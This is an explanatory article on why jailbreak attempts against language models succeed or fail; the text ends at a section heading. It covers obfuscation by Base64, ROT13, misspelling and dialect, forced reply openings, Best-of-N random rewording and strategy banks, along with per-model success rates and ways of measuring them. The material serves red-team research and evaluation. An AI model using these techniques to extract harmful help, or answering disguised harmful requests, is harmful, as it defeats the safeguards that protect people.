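# Why the same harmful request succeeds in one wording and fails in another: obfuscation, chance and measurement in jailbreak testing

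## The same request in different words, and how an attempt is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and often add filters around them. A model may still refuse a request but answer it when the user misspells it, translates it or puts it into verse, and sometimes when the user sends the same text again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists rephrasing as one way users can still obtain harmful output. Researchers use the term jailbreak for an input that gets a model to give help its training or filters should have withheld, and red team for the people who look for such inputs to expose the weakness.

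Obfuscation is a kind of jailbreak that changes the form of a request but not what it asks for. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of seven families of jailbreak, including role play and persuasion.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | How do I boil an egg? |
| Misspelled | Hwo do I biol an egg? |
| Encoded | Ubj qb V obvy na rtt? |
| Translated | Comment faire bouillir un œuf ? |
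| Verse | The pan is full, the stove is lit, / I have an egg: how do I boil it? |

The encoded line moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. These are five wordings of one request. The request is what the user wants to know, and a wording is one way of writing it. A good answer to the plain question would serve for all five. Safety researchers reword harmful requests in the same way on a larger scale. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and put each into 20 further forms, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and other languages. The share of these 8,800 extra wordings that models answered varied a good deal from form to form.

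### What the model receives

A language model works on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. Most tokenizers compress text by giving a common word a single token and splitting a rare string into several, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. A typo turns a common word into a rare string. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, while "youneg" is two, "you" and "neg". Adding a space or a capital letter can also change the tokens. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe and Clymo (2026) ran variants of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer and counted 22 distinct tokens. The misspelled egg question therefore shares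 some of its tokens with the plain one, while the encoded and French versions share almost none.

Models can often read the result anyway. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 when it was given Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. Some changes reduce accuracy far more. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them easy questions. Typos and similar noise in English reduced their accuracy by 15% on average, and decorative Unicode lettering reduced it by 53%.

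The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each position it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. Suppose that at temperature 1 there are two possible tokens, one that opens a refusal, at 90%, and one that opens an answer, at 10%. The odds of a refusal are 9 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and the answer's share drops to about 1%. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, giving 3 to 1, and the answer's share rises to 25%. A real refusal doesn't necessarily depend on one token, but chance affects every draw in this way.

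A seed is a number that fixes a sequence of random draws so that a tester can repeat it. According to Cohere's documentation page *predictable outputs*, the same seed yields the same tokens, although a model update may invalidate the seed. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and does not guarantee determinism. Some models, including Claude 5 Sonnet, no longer accept a temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Outside testers therefore often cannot eliminate chance. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that accuracy can vary by up to 15% between runs even when hosted models are set to be deterministic.

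A refusal can come from the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests, or from filters, which are separate checks that developers may add to the model's input and output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements at Anthropic. In the older one, an input classifier checks the user's text and an output classifier checks the response by itself. The newer one checks the user's text, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it. It checks the response alongside the user's text because a response can look innocent without the request it answers. A user may not know which part produced a refusal, so in jailbreak testing the target model means the model together with any filters around it.

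### From wording to score

An attempt is one wording, sent once, and the response to it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for this. A base prompt P states the request. A transformation τ turns it into the wording τ(P). The system L, with settings φ such as the temperature, returns a response R = L(τ(P); φ). A judge J scores the pair (R; P) as 1 or 0. The pair includes P because the judge has to compare the response with the original request rather than the disguised text. The table adds the filters and marks where chance can enter.

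| Step | What happens | Where chance can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The tester writes or generates a text that carries the request | A model or random rule that does the rewriting gives a new text on each run |
| Input filter | A check blocks the text or lets it through | Hardly at all with a fixed score and threshold; more if the filter is itself a model that samples its verdict |
| Model | The model writes a response | At every token, and in how the provider runs the model |
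| Output filter | A check releases the response or puts a refusal in its place | A fixed rule still meets a different response each time |
| Judge | A person, rule or model decides whether the attacker got what the request asked for | People and sampled models can score the same response differently on a second reading |
| Aggregation | The tester turns many verdicts into one rate | Not in the arithmetic, but in which requests and responses the tester happened to collect |

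*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a design in which a classifier decided which requests needed any defence. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. The improved design adds an output filter, in which the model re-reads its own response in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it finds harm. A separate classifier scores the attacks. If the filter also scored them by the same rule, every response it let through would count as safe, and the measured success rate would be zero even if users received harmful responses.

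Judges also differ in what they count as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions. The loosest counts anything short of a refusal, even a wrong answer, while the strictest counts only correct and complete help that someone could carry out. Judges can also disagree about what a refusal is. If a response opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" and then helps, Xie and colleagues label it fulfilment because it contains substantial content that assists with the request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, would label the same response a refusal because at least one sentence in it declines the task. Judges also make mistakes, but this disagreement comes from their different rules.

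### Three rates and one formula

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the usual headline number, and the name misleads. It sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it normally gives the share of requests for which the attacker succeeded, however many attempts that took. Three separate rates remove the ambiguity:

- The per-attempt rate is the share of single attempts that succeed.
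- The any-of-k rate is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- The all-of-k rate is the share of requests for which every one of k attempts succeeds.

If a tester makes N attempts at a request and c of them succeed, the per-attempt rate is c/N. To estimate the any-of-k and all-of-k rates, the tester averages over every possible group of k attempts from the N on record. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates the any-of-k rate as 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), and *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, estimates the all-of-k rate as C(c, k)/C(N, k). With two successes in eight attempts, the per-attempt rate is 25%, the any-of-4 rate is 79% and the all-of-4 rate is zero.

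Two models can rank differently depending on which success rate is used. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model and an Opus model each tried 25 tasks eight times. Gemini completed 19 tasks (76%) at least once but none all eight times, while Opus completed 17 (68%) at least once and six (24%) all eight times. Gemini therefore ranks higher on the any-of-8 rate, and Opus on the all-of-8 rate. The any-of-k rate matters to someone who needs a harmful answer only once, while the all-of-k rate is closer to what a red team needs when it has to reproduce a failure for a developer.

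A short formula connects the per-attempt rate to the any-of-k rate. Let each attempt at a request succeed with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since the attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case, which gives

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an attempt that succeeds with probability p = 0.01. The chance that 90 such attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%, even though each attempt still has only a 1% chance. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which is one in ten thousand for two attempts.

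By the same formula, a tester who sends ten attempts at p = 0.01 will see ten refusals about nine times out of ten. A record with no successes therefore does not show that the probability is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* makes this point about agents in general.

Both assumptions can fail. A static attack, which applies a fixed change and tries again, may come close to meeting them. An adaptive attack revises the wording based on the model's replies, so p changes and the attempts depend on one another. p must also be the rate for a single request, not an average over many. If one of 100 requests always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average per-attempt rate is 1%, and the share of requests that succeed at least once in 90 attempts is also 1%, not 60%.

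Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks. If every task had shared that probability, the model would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of tasks and at least one on practically all of them. It actually passed all eight on 44% of tasks and at least one on 87%, because it almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed others. Reporting a jailbreak result as a single average hides the same kind of difference between requests.

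### When two wordings stop asking the same thing

All of this assumes that the wordings make the same request, which is not quite true even in the egg example. A French translator who chose "œuf dur", a hard-boiled egg, would have ruled out soft-boiled ones. The verse mentions a full pan and a lit stove, so a literal reader could leave out filling the pan and lighting the stove. Rewording a harmful request often makes it milder, and a model that answers the milder version has not complied with the original.

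Some researchers use written criteria to decide whether a reworded request is still the same request. In *DARWIN* (2026), a project that develops jailbreaks and defences against each other, a model compares the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential target or constraint. The rewording may use a new language or a fictional frame, but it may not switch from harmful help to prevention, criticism or general discussion. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) scores reworded instructions to computer-using agents from 0 to 100: 100 for an identical goal, 75 when a minor constraint has changed, and 50 when a significant secondary goal has been added or removed. A scale handles partial changes better than a yes-or-no judgement, but someone still has to choose the score at which two requests count as the same.

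Automatic paraphrasing makes the problem worse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to reword phrases from harmful training data at three levels. The mildest kept the main objects and actions, the next dropped constraints such as the word "legally", and the last left out whole objects and events. These omissions were deliberate, but a tester who generates paraphrases in bulk without checking them can introduce similar ones by accident.

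Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wording on harmless prompts that eight open models tended to refuse. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful association lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. The request stayed the same, so the larger drop is an effect of wording. Where the trigger was a phrase such as "without getting caught", they deleted it, and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points. They note that the deletion changes the request. The comparison between the two kinds of edit is rough because the figures come from different prompts, but a study that mixed them would attribute the combined effect to obfuscation.

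Changing a request's grammar can also slightly change what it asks for. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that harmful requests were refused most often when phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). Harmless prompts were also refused most often in those two forms (25% and 30%, respectively), which suggests that grammatical form has some effect by itself. But a command to write instructions doesn't ask for quite the same thing as a question about how something works.

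A model can also respond to a different request from the one the user meant. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and reviewed 50 final responses from Vicuna, an older open model. In 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

### Three explanations

Safety training may cover fewer forms of input than the model can read. Giarrusso and colleagues, following earlier work by Wei and others, call this mismatched generalization. Success may instead be largely a matter of chance, with each new wording acting as another random draw. Or the measurement may create much of the variation, through lenient judges, altered requests and success rates that are defined differently.

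These explanations can all be true at once, in different proportions, but they lead to different predictions. If training missed a form of the request, that form should work repeatedly until developers train on it. If chance explains most successes, repeating the plain request should work nearly as well, and a single success should often fail to repeat. If measurement error explains most of them, many should disappear once a strict judge reads the answers. The explanations therefore lead to different answers to four questions: whether obfuscation still works on current models, whether a wording that worked once works again, whether the answer it produces is useful, and how a red team should report a finding that does not always reproduce.

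## The view that safety training covers fewer forms than the model can read

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from a vast collection that includes code and many languages. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, using far fewer examples. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks work because the model learns to read and follow instructions in unusual forms of text, but its safety training contains few or no refusals in those forms. They called this mismatched generalization.

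Their clearest example is Base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 text looks like gibberish to a person, but a large model can learn to decode it in pretraining. Wei and colleagues thought safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural. They could not check because the companies keep their training data private, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

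They also proposed a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement in ordinary text. On GPT-4, this instruction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 3% to 22%. The share was 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting.

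Obfuscation mainly exploits mismatched generalization, while role play mostly exploits competing objectives. Later papers often repeat this two-part explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis, but adds that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail under particular jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the mismatch as overfitting, because safety training uses limited data and the model learns the patterns in that data too narrowly. If so, techniques that a model resists one at a time might succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in training. In the 2023 tests, Base64 alone got GPT-4 to answer 34% of requests, and the best combination of techniques got it to answer 94%.

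### Three predictions

If mismatched generalization is the explanation, a harmful request in a given encoding should fail on a model too weak to read the encoding, succeed on a model that can read it but hasn't learned to refuse requests written in it, and fail again once safety training covers it. The success rate of any one encoding should therefore rise and later fall over successive models.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. They sorted the responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without grading whether the answers were correct. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered, with the share of unclear responses in brackets.

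| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% (0%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Request and response both in Base64 | 3% (91%) | 34% (0%) | 38% (6%) |
| Only the request in Base64 | 0% (47%) | 9% (3%) | 0% (3%) |

The second row fits the first two predictions well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, mostly gave unclear responses, and it also failed on a harmless request in Base64. GPT-4 and Claude could read Base64, and they answered about a third of the harmful requests. GPT-4 could barely read ROT13, the thirteen-place letter shift from the egg example. Twenty of its 32 responses were unclear, and it answered the request in five of the other twelve. Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might read ROT13 reliably and so become vulnerable to requests written in it.

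Smaller models still show the first pattern. None of the models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, and that jailbreak had no effect on them. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could, but only about a fifth of their responses passed even a low threshold for harmfulness.

The last row of the table doesn't fit the view well. With only the request in Base64, GPT-4 answered three of 32 requests, compared with one in plain text, and Claude answered none. Most of the effect appeared only when the model also had to respond in Base64. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening of the response influences whether the model refuses, which the cheerful-agreement trick also exploits. Another possibility is that the model never learned to refuse in Base64. The table can't distinguish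 between these explanations, so Base64, the best-known example of mismatched generalization, may work partly by changing how the response opens.

The 2023 paper's evidence for the third prediction comes from role play. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods worked on Claude. This looks like the result of training that covers only one family of prompts. But role play isn't an encoding, so this evidence supports the prediction only by analogy.

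Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play frames, so its result of zero may partly reflect a tendency to refuse the frame regardless of the request. Similarly, a model that refuses all encoded text would look perfectly safe in a test that uses only harmful requests, even if it could not tell which ones were harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tests for this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes. Each request appears in plain text, in a template without any encoding, and in the template with the encoding. The template is tested separately because it includes a statement that the text is encoded and instructions to work with the encoding, which may themselves change how often the model refuses. The main measure is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

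The four models in that test differed much more than chance would produce in how many harmful plain-text requests they refused. When the requests were encoded, those differences shrank to about what chance could explain, and the models differed instead in how many harmless requests they refused. Ranking the models by their refusals of encoded harmful requests would therefore give little evidence of which one had learned to recognise harm in the encoding.

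Filters can have the same gap. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also argue that making the model bigger doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because a bigger model can read more forms and each new form needs its own protection.

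### Evidence from inside models

As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, for instance to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

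Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activations at the last token of the prompt in four small open models. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 on plain requests. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Researchers can also find a direction, by averaging the activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over many harmless ones:

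v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction, another list of numbers that researchers can add to the model's activations, or remove from them, while the model runs. *HARC* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues did the subtraction at a token just after the user's request. Removing the resulting direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so it became known as the refusal direction. The same subtraction at the last token of the request gives a different direction, which tracks harmfulness.

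Describing a model's representation of harm as a single direction is a simplification. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly found the direction that best identified harmful content, removed it and looked for another. Each of the first hundred directions separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly.

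A harmful request in an unfamiliar form could still produce the model's internal signal for harmfulness without triggering the one for refusal. Something similar can happen after further training on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a probe trained before this further training separated harmful from harmless requests as well afterward as it had before, when applied at the request itself. At the last token before the response, in the models whose refusals had weakened, the probe kept only 38% of the original separation. Retraining the probe raised that to 67%, so some of the information was still there in a changed form.

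The relationship between the two signals also varies by topic. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of harm and subtracted the part that all kinds share. They then added what remained to the activations for harmless prompts. In a Qwen model, the direction for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model labelled harmful by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals on only 1.0% of prompts. The direction for illegal activity raised harmful labels by 5.1 points and produced refusals on 7.1%.

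Across the three models Park and colleagues tested, the ranking of topics was nearly the same for harmful labels (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97) but less similar for refusals (0.59 to 0.80). This is roughly what we would expect if models learn about harm from similar pretraining text and learn to refuse from each developer's own examples, but they did not test that explanation.

These experiments used ordinary text, so they make it plausible that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but they don't show that obfuscation causes this. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* provides closer evidence. A probe trained only on plain text had limited ability to detect harm in ciphers it had not seen, and each further family of ciphers added to its training data improved that ability. The view predicts this dependence on training coverage, but the result is for a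 monitor, not the model's own refusals.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a more hopeful result with five ciphers and a different kind of probe. After fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 the encodings, the probe came close to its plain-text AUROC of 99.90% without retraining. Perhaps a model that reads a cipher fluently produces much the same activations as it would for the plain text, including the harm signal. Kwon found, by contrast, that encodings a model cannot decode weaken the signal.

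"Safety training did not cover this form" could describe two different failures. The model may decode the request without representing it as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful and answer anyway. More refusal examples in the same encoding might fix either failure, but a monitor that reads the model's activations would help only with the second.

Jailbreaks that carry over from one model to another provide another test of this view. Across 20 open-weight models and 33 jailbreaks, carry-over was more common between models with similar activations on harmless prompts, and for jailbreaks that were strong on the first model. Persona prompts, which ask the model to play a character, carried over far more often than ciphers. Mismatched generalization can easily explain why ciphers carried over less, since models differ in which ciphers they can read and probably in which ones their safety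 training included.

The similarity result is harder to reconcile with this view. Training one model on another's answers to harmless questions made their activations more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred more often, even though the training also included refusals of harmful requests. This suggests that models share weaknesses in how they represent requests, in addition to any gaps in their safety data.

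### Whether single words matter

Swapping one English word for another is a much smaller change than encoding the request in Base64. If it changes whether the model refuses, safety training may have gaps even within plain English. Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about this.

Kwon wrote a list of trigger words in eight categories, such as weapons, drugs and fraud, and compared harmful requests that contained at least one of them with harmful requests that contained none. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of both. The probe's average harm score was also nearly the same, 0.983 with trigger words and 0.982 without. The model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 8% of ordinary harmless prompts, but the two groups came from different collections, so the gap is an upper bound on the effect of the words.

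Zhang and colleagues also tried their synonym swaps on harmful requests that their models normally refused. They replaced the word that contributed most to refusal, usually the one that named the harm. Refusal fell in all five sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Drop in refusal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 9.1 |
| 27 | 7.6 |

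The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. A small effect can't be seen when the refusal rate is 100%. If Kwon took the most probable token at each step, as in the paper's main runs, the probability of a refusal could have dropped a lot without changing any response. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1, which makes such a drop visible.

Kwon repeated the comparison on SmolLM2, a model that refuses less, and found refusal rates of 66% with trigger words and 59% without. This 7-point drop is close to the drop for the largest Qwen3.5 model. But with 120 requests in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect.

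The prompts also differ. Kwon's two groups contain different requests from AdvBench, with no trigger words edited out. The requests without listed words can still be blunt. One, for example, names the crime of insider trading. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the same request and searched for the most influential word, so one would expect their method to show a larger effect.

The synonym substitutions may also have changed some of the requests. For about a quarter of the prompts, no synonym kept the meaning and lost the harmful association. For the rest, two independent AI judges accepted only 58% and 71% of the rewrites as the same request, compared with 81% and 95% of edits to unimportant words. On the rewrites that both judges accepted, refusal fell by 1 to 10 points across the eight models, which is a better estimate of the effect of wording than the original 8 to 23 points.

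The two experiments are therefore compatible. In both, refusal depends mainly on harmful content, and single words have a modest additional effect on models that refuse inconsistently. This effect shrinks as the Qwen3.5 models get larger, except between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. So scale seems to help with vocabulary, although Wei and colleagues worried that it would open up new encodings.

Adding a word gives a cleaner test because the request stays in place. Zhang and colleagues appended an unrelated harmful word to prompts that their models had answered at least some of the time, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 points depending on the model. They also computed a direction from matched pairs of harmful and neutral words, and adding or subtracting it raised or lowered refusal in all eight models. Words that name a literary style lowered refusal of harmful requests, by about 19 points in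 one Qwen model. Words that the researchers picked by hand to suggest education, authorisation or fiction did not lower it in that model.

These findings fit a model that learned to refuse partly by vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that this sensitivity comes from safety training. Showing that would require measuring it at several points during training to see when it appears.

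### A dialect, or what comes with it

Languages and dialects with little written text look like ideal cases for mismatched generalization, since a model may read them well enough to follow a request while its safety examples come mostly from major languages. Earlier work had reported high success with classical Chinese, using a program to search for effective prompts. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) extended the method to Shanghainese and Cantonese and tested which of its components made it effective.

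The program builds prompts from a strategy bank, a set of options such as the role given to the model or the scenario around the request. Some options concern style and others add cultural framing. Xu ran 1,800 evaluations, testing 50 harmful requests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner with components switched on and off. A later control replaced the cultural options with neutral ones.

| Condition | Share of requests judged successful |
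|---|---|
| English, Mandarin or dialect, without a strategy bank | 0–8% |
| Dialect, cultural framing held fixed | 100% |
| Standard Mandarin, with cultural framing | 98–100% |
| Dialect, with cultural framing | 100% |
| English, Mandarin or a Chinese register, with a culture-neutral bank | 100% |

Translating prompts into a dialect had almost no effect by itself. Once the bank was in use, prompts in standard Mandarin or English worked just as well as those in dialect. The effect came from the bank and did not require its cultural content.

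The comparison isn't quite even, because the program could try up to 25 prompts per request, while each translation got one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 25 attempts would produce at least one success for about 88% of requests. But the culture-neutral bank needed only 1.24 to 1.54 attempts on average, so extra attempts can't account for most of its advantage. Xu could not fully separate the effect of the search from that of a well-built first prompt. In a partial test without the adaptive search, limited to one register and one model, all 33 requests succeeded.

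The success rates near 100% are less reliable than the contrast between conditions. The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the targets, and under a second judge the top rate fell to 88.8%. The scoring rule also added 20 points for passing a keyword check, with success set at 80 out of 120. Xu rescored a sample of 216 responses, half of them from conditions without a bank. Without the keyword points, and with the same threshold, the success rate was about 5% using GPT-4o's verdicts and about 45% using the second judge's. The bank clearly changed the responses, but estimates of how often it produced substantial help depend heavily on the judge.

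This evidence counts against a simple version of mismatched generalization, in which a dialect gets past refusal because it is under-represented. Defenders of the view could reply that both models' safety training already extended to Chinese dialects. They could also count the roles and scenarios in the bank as forms that training had missed. But roles and scenarios are standard examples of competing objectives, and if any successful prompt counts as an uncovered form, the view no longer predicts which prompts will succeed.

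Dialect did affect how many attempts the full program needed. On GPT-4o it averaged 2.56 attempts for classical Chinese, 3.54 for Shanghainese and 5.14 for Cantonese. Cantonese, which has a larger presence online than Shanghainese, also needed the most attempts on DeepSeek-Reasoner. These results would fit a weaker coverage effect, but Xu had no measure of how much of each dialect the models had seen in training.

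### Two misspellings of one sentence

The view best explains why whole families of forms, such as Base64 or role play, succeed. It explains the effects of small random changes less well. "How do I biol an egg?" and "How do I boil an geg?" are both misspelled English, and it is hard to see why safety training would cover one and miss the other. Yet one random misspelling of a harmful request can get an answer where another gets a refusal.

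Some of this depends on which word is changed. A typo in the word that names the harm may turn it into unfamiliar tokens and weaken its effect on refusal, while a typo elsewhere leaves that word intact. But the effects of individual substitutions were hard to predict even when the substitutions were deliberate. Zhang and colleagues scored tens of thousands of words by their usual effect on a model's activations. The difference in score between a word and its synonym barely correlated with the change in refusal in a particular prompt (−0.05 to 0.16). The shift in activations caused by the edit correlated with it much more strongly (0.31 to 0.80), but they had to run the model on the edited prompt to measure that shift.

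If every misspelling counted as a separate form that training either covered or missed, the explanation would fit any result, and nobody could use it to predict which misspelling will work. It also can't explain why a model refuses a request on one attempt and answers the same text on the next, because the form is identical both times.

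## The view that success is largely chance and rewording adds more chances

Chance can explain why a model refuses a prompt once and answers it the next time, and it might also explain many successful rewordings. A misspelled prompt would then be just another attempt, with the same small chance of success as any other.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) supplied the main evidence for this view. The method tries a request up to N times, each time with a new random wording, and succeeds if any attempt works.

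### Thousands of attempts at each request

Hughes and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A program changed the text of each request at random, for instance by switching capitals or scrambling letters, sent the result to the target model and had GPT-4o judge the response. It repeated this with new random changes to the original request until GPT-4o judged a response harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. The program did not use the model's earlier replies to choose its changes, so this was a static attack. The researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand and counted it as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the answer was incomplete.

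The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single attempt with the plain wording succeeded for one of the 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rise from 0.6% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines the effects of random rewording and 9,999 extra attempts.

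The method also worked when Hughes and colleagues wrote requests into images or read them aloud, using random fonts or background noise instead of scrambled letters. In a later version of the paper, Hughes and colleagues (2025) added reasoning models such as o1 to the list. All of these models are now old. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that static obfuscation succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, two newer models, although these are shares of attempts, not requests.

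### Rewording compared with plain repetition

A tester can separate the effect of wording from luck by comparing many rewordings of a request with the same number of attempts at one unchanged wording. Suppose rewordings succeed 1% of the time on average. This could be because every wording works on 1% of attempts, or because one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. In both cases, 100 fresh wordings have a 63% chance of at least one success. But 100 attempts with a single wording, picked at random, have a 63% chance in the first case and only a 1% chance in the second. The larger the advantage of rewording over repetition, the more the outcome depends on the wording.

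Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 random rewordings succeeded for 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which must have been about 7%. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was 22-fold on one model and 3.5-fold on the other, so plain repetition must have reached about 3% on the first and somewhat under 20% on the second. The paper's text and cost table match these two models to opposite success rates, probably because the text swapped their names.

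Random variation in a model's responses produces some successes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests when each was tried once and about 7% when each was allowed 500 attempts, but rewording the requests produced far more successes.

The results at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token, support the same conclusion. Repeating the plain request 500 times at this setting barely raised the success rate, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random rewording still worked, although moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered its success rate over 10,000 attempts by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between.

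Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method works by adding variance to the input, rather than through the properties of any particular change. That fairly describes the attacker's position, since the attacker can't tell which wording will work and has to keep trying, but it is less accurate about the model. At temperature 0 the text almost entirely determines the response, so if one scrambled version gets an answer and another gets a refusal, the difference between the two texts caused it, and chance determined which texts the program produced.

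The researchers also looked for patterns in the wordings that worked. They gave the target models lists of successful and unsuccessful wordings and asked for a description of each list, but the models identified no difference. With audio, the researchers found no significant relationship between the random changes and the content of the request. Asking a model to find a difference is a weak test, though, and there could be a pattern that no reader would see in the text.

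*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used a linear probe on a model's activations to predict whether one wording of a request would succeed more or less often than others. The activations came from the last token of the reworded prompt, before the model had written anything. On data not used to train the probe, its predictions accounted for 69% of the variation between wordings. The experiment used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of its "wordings" added random noise to the numbers that represent the text instead of changing letters. Still, the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the effects of synonyms were easier to predict after running the model.

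### More samples or better wordings

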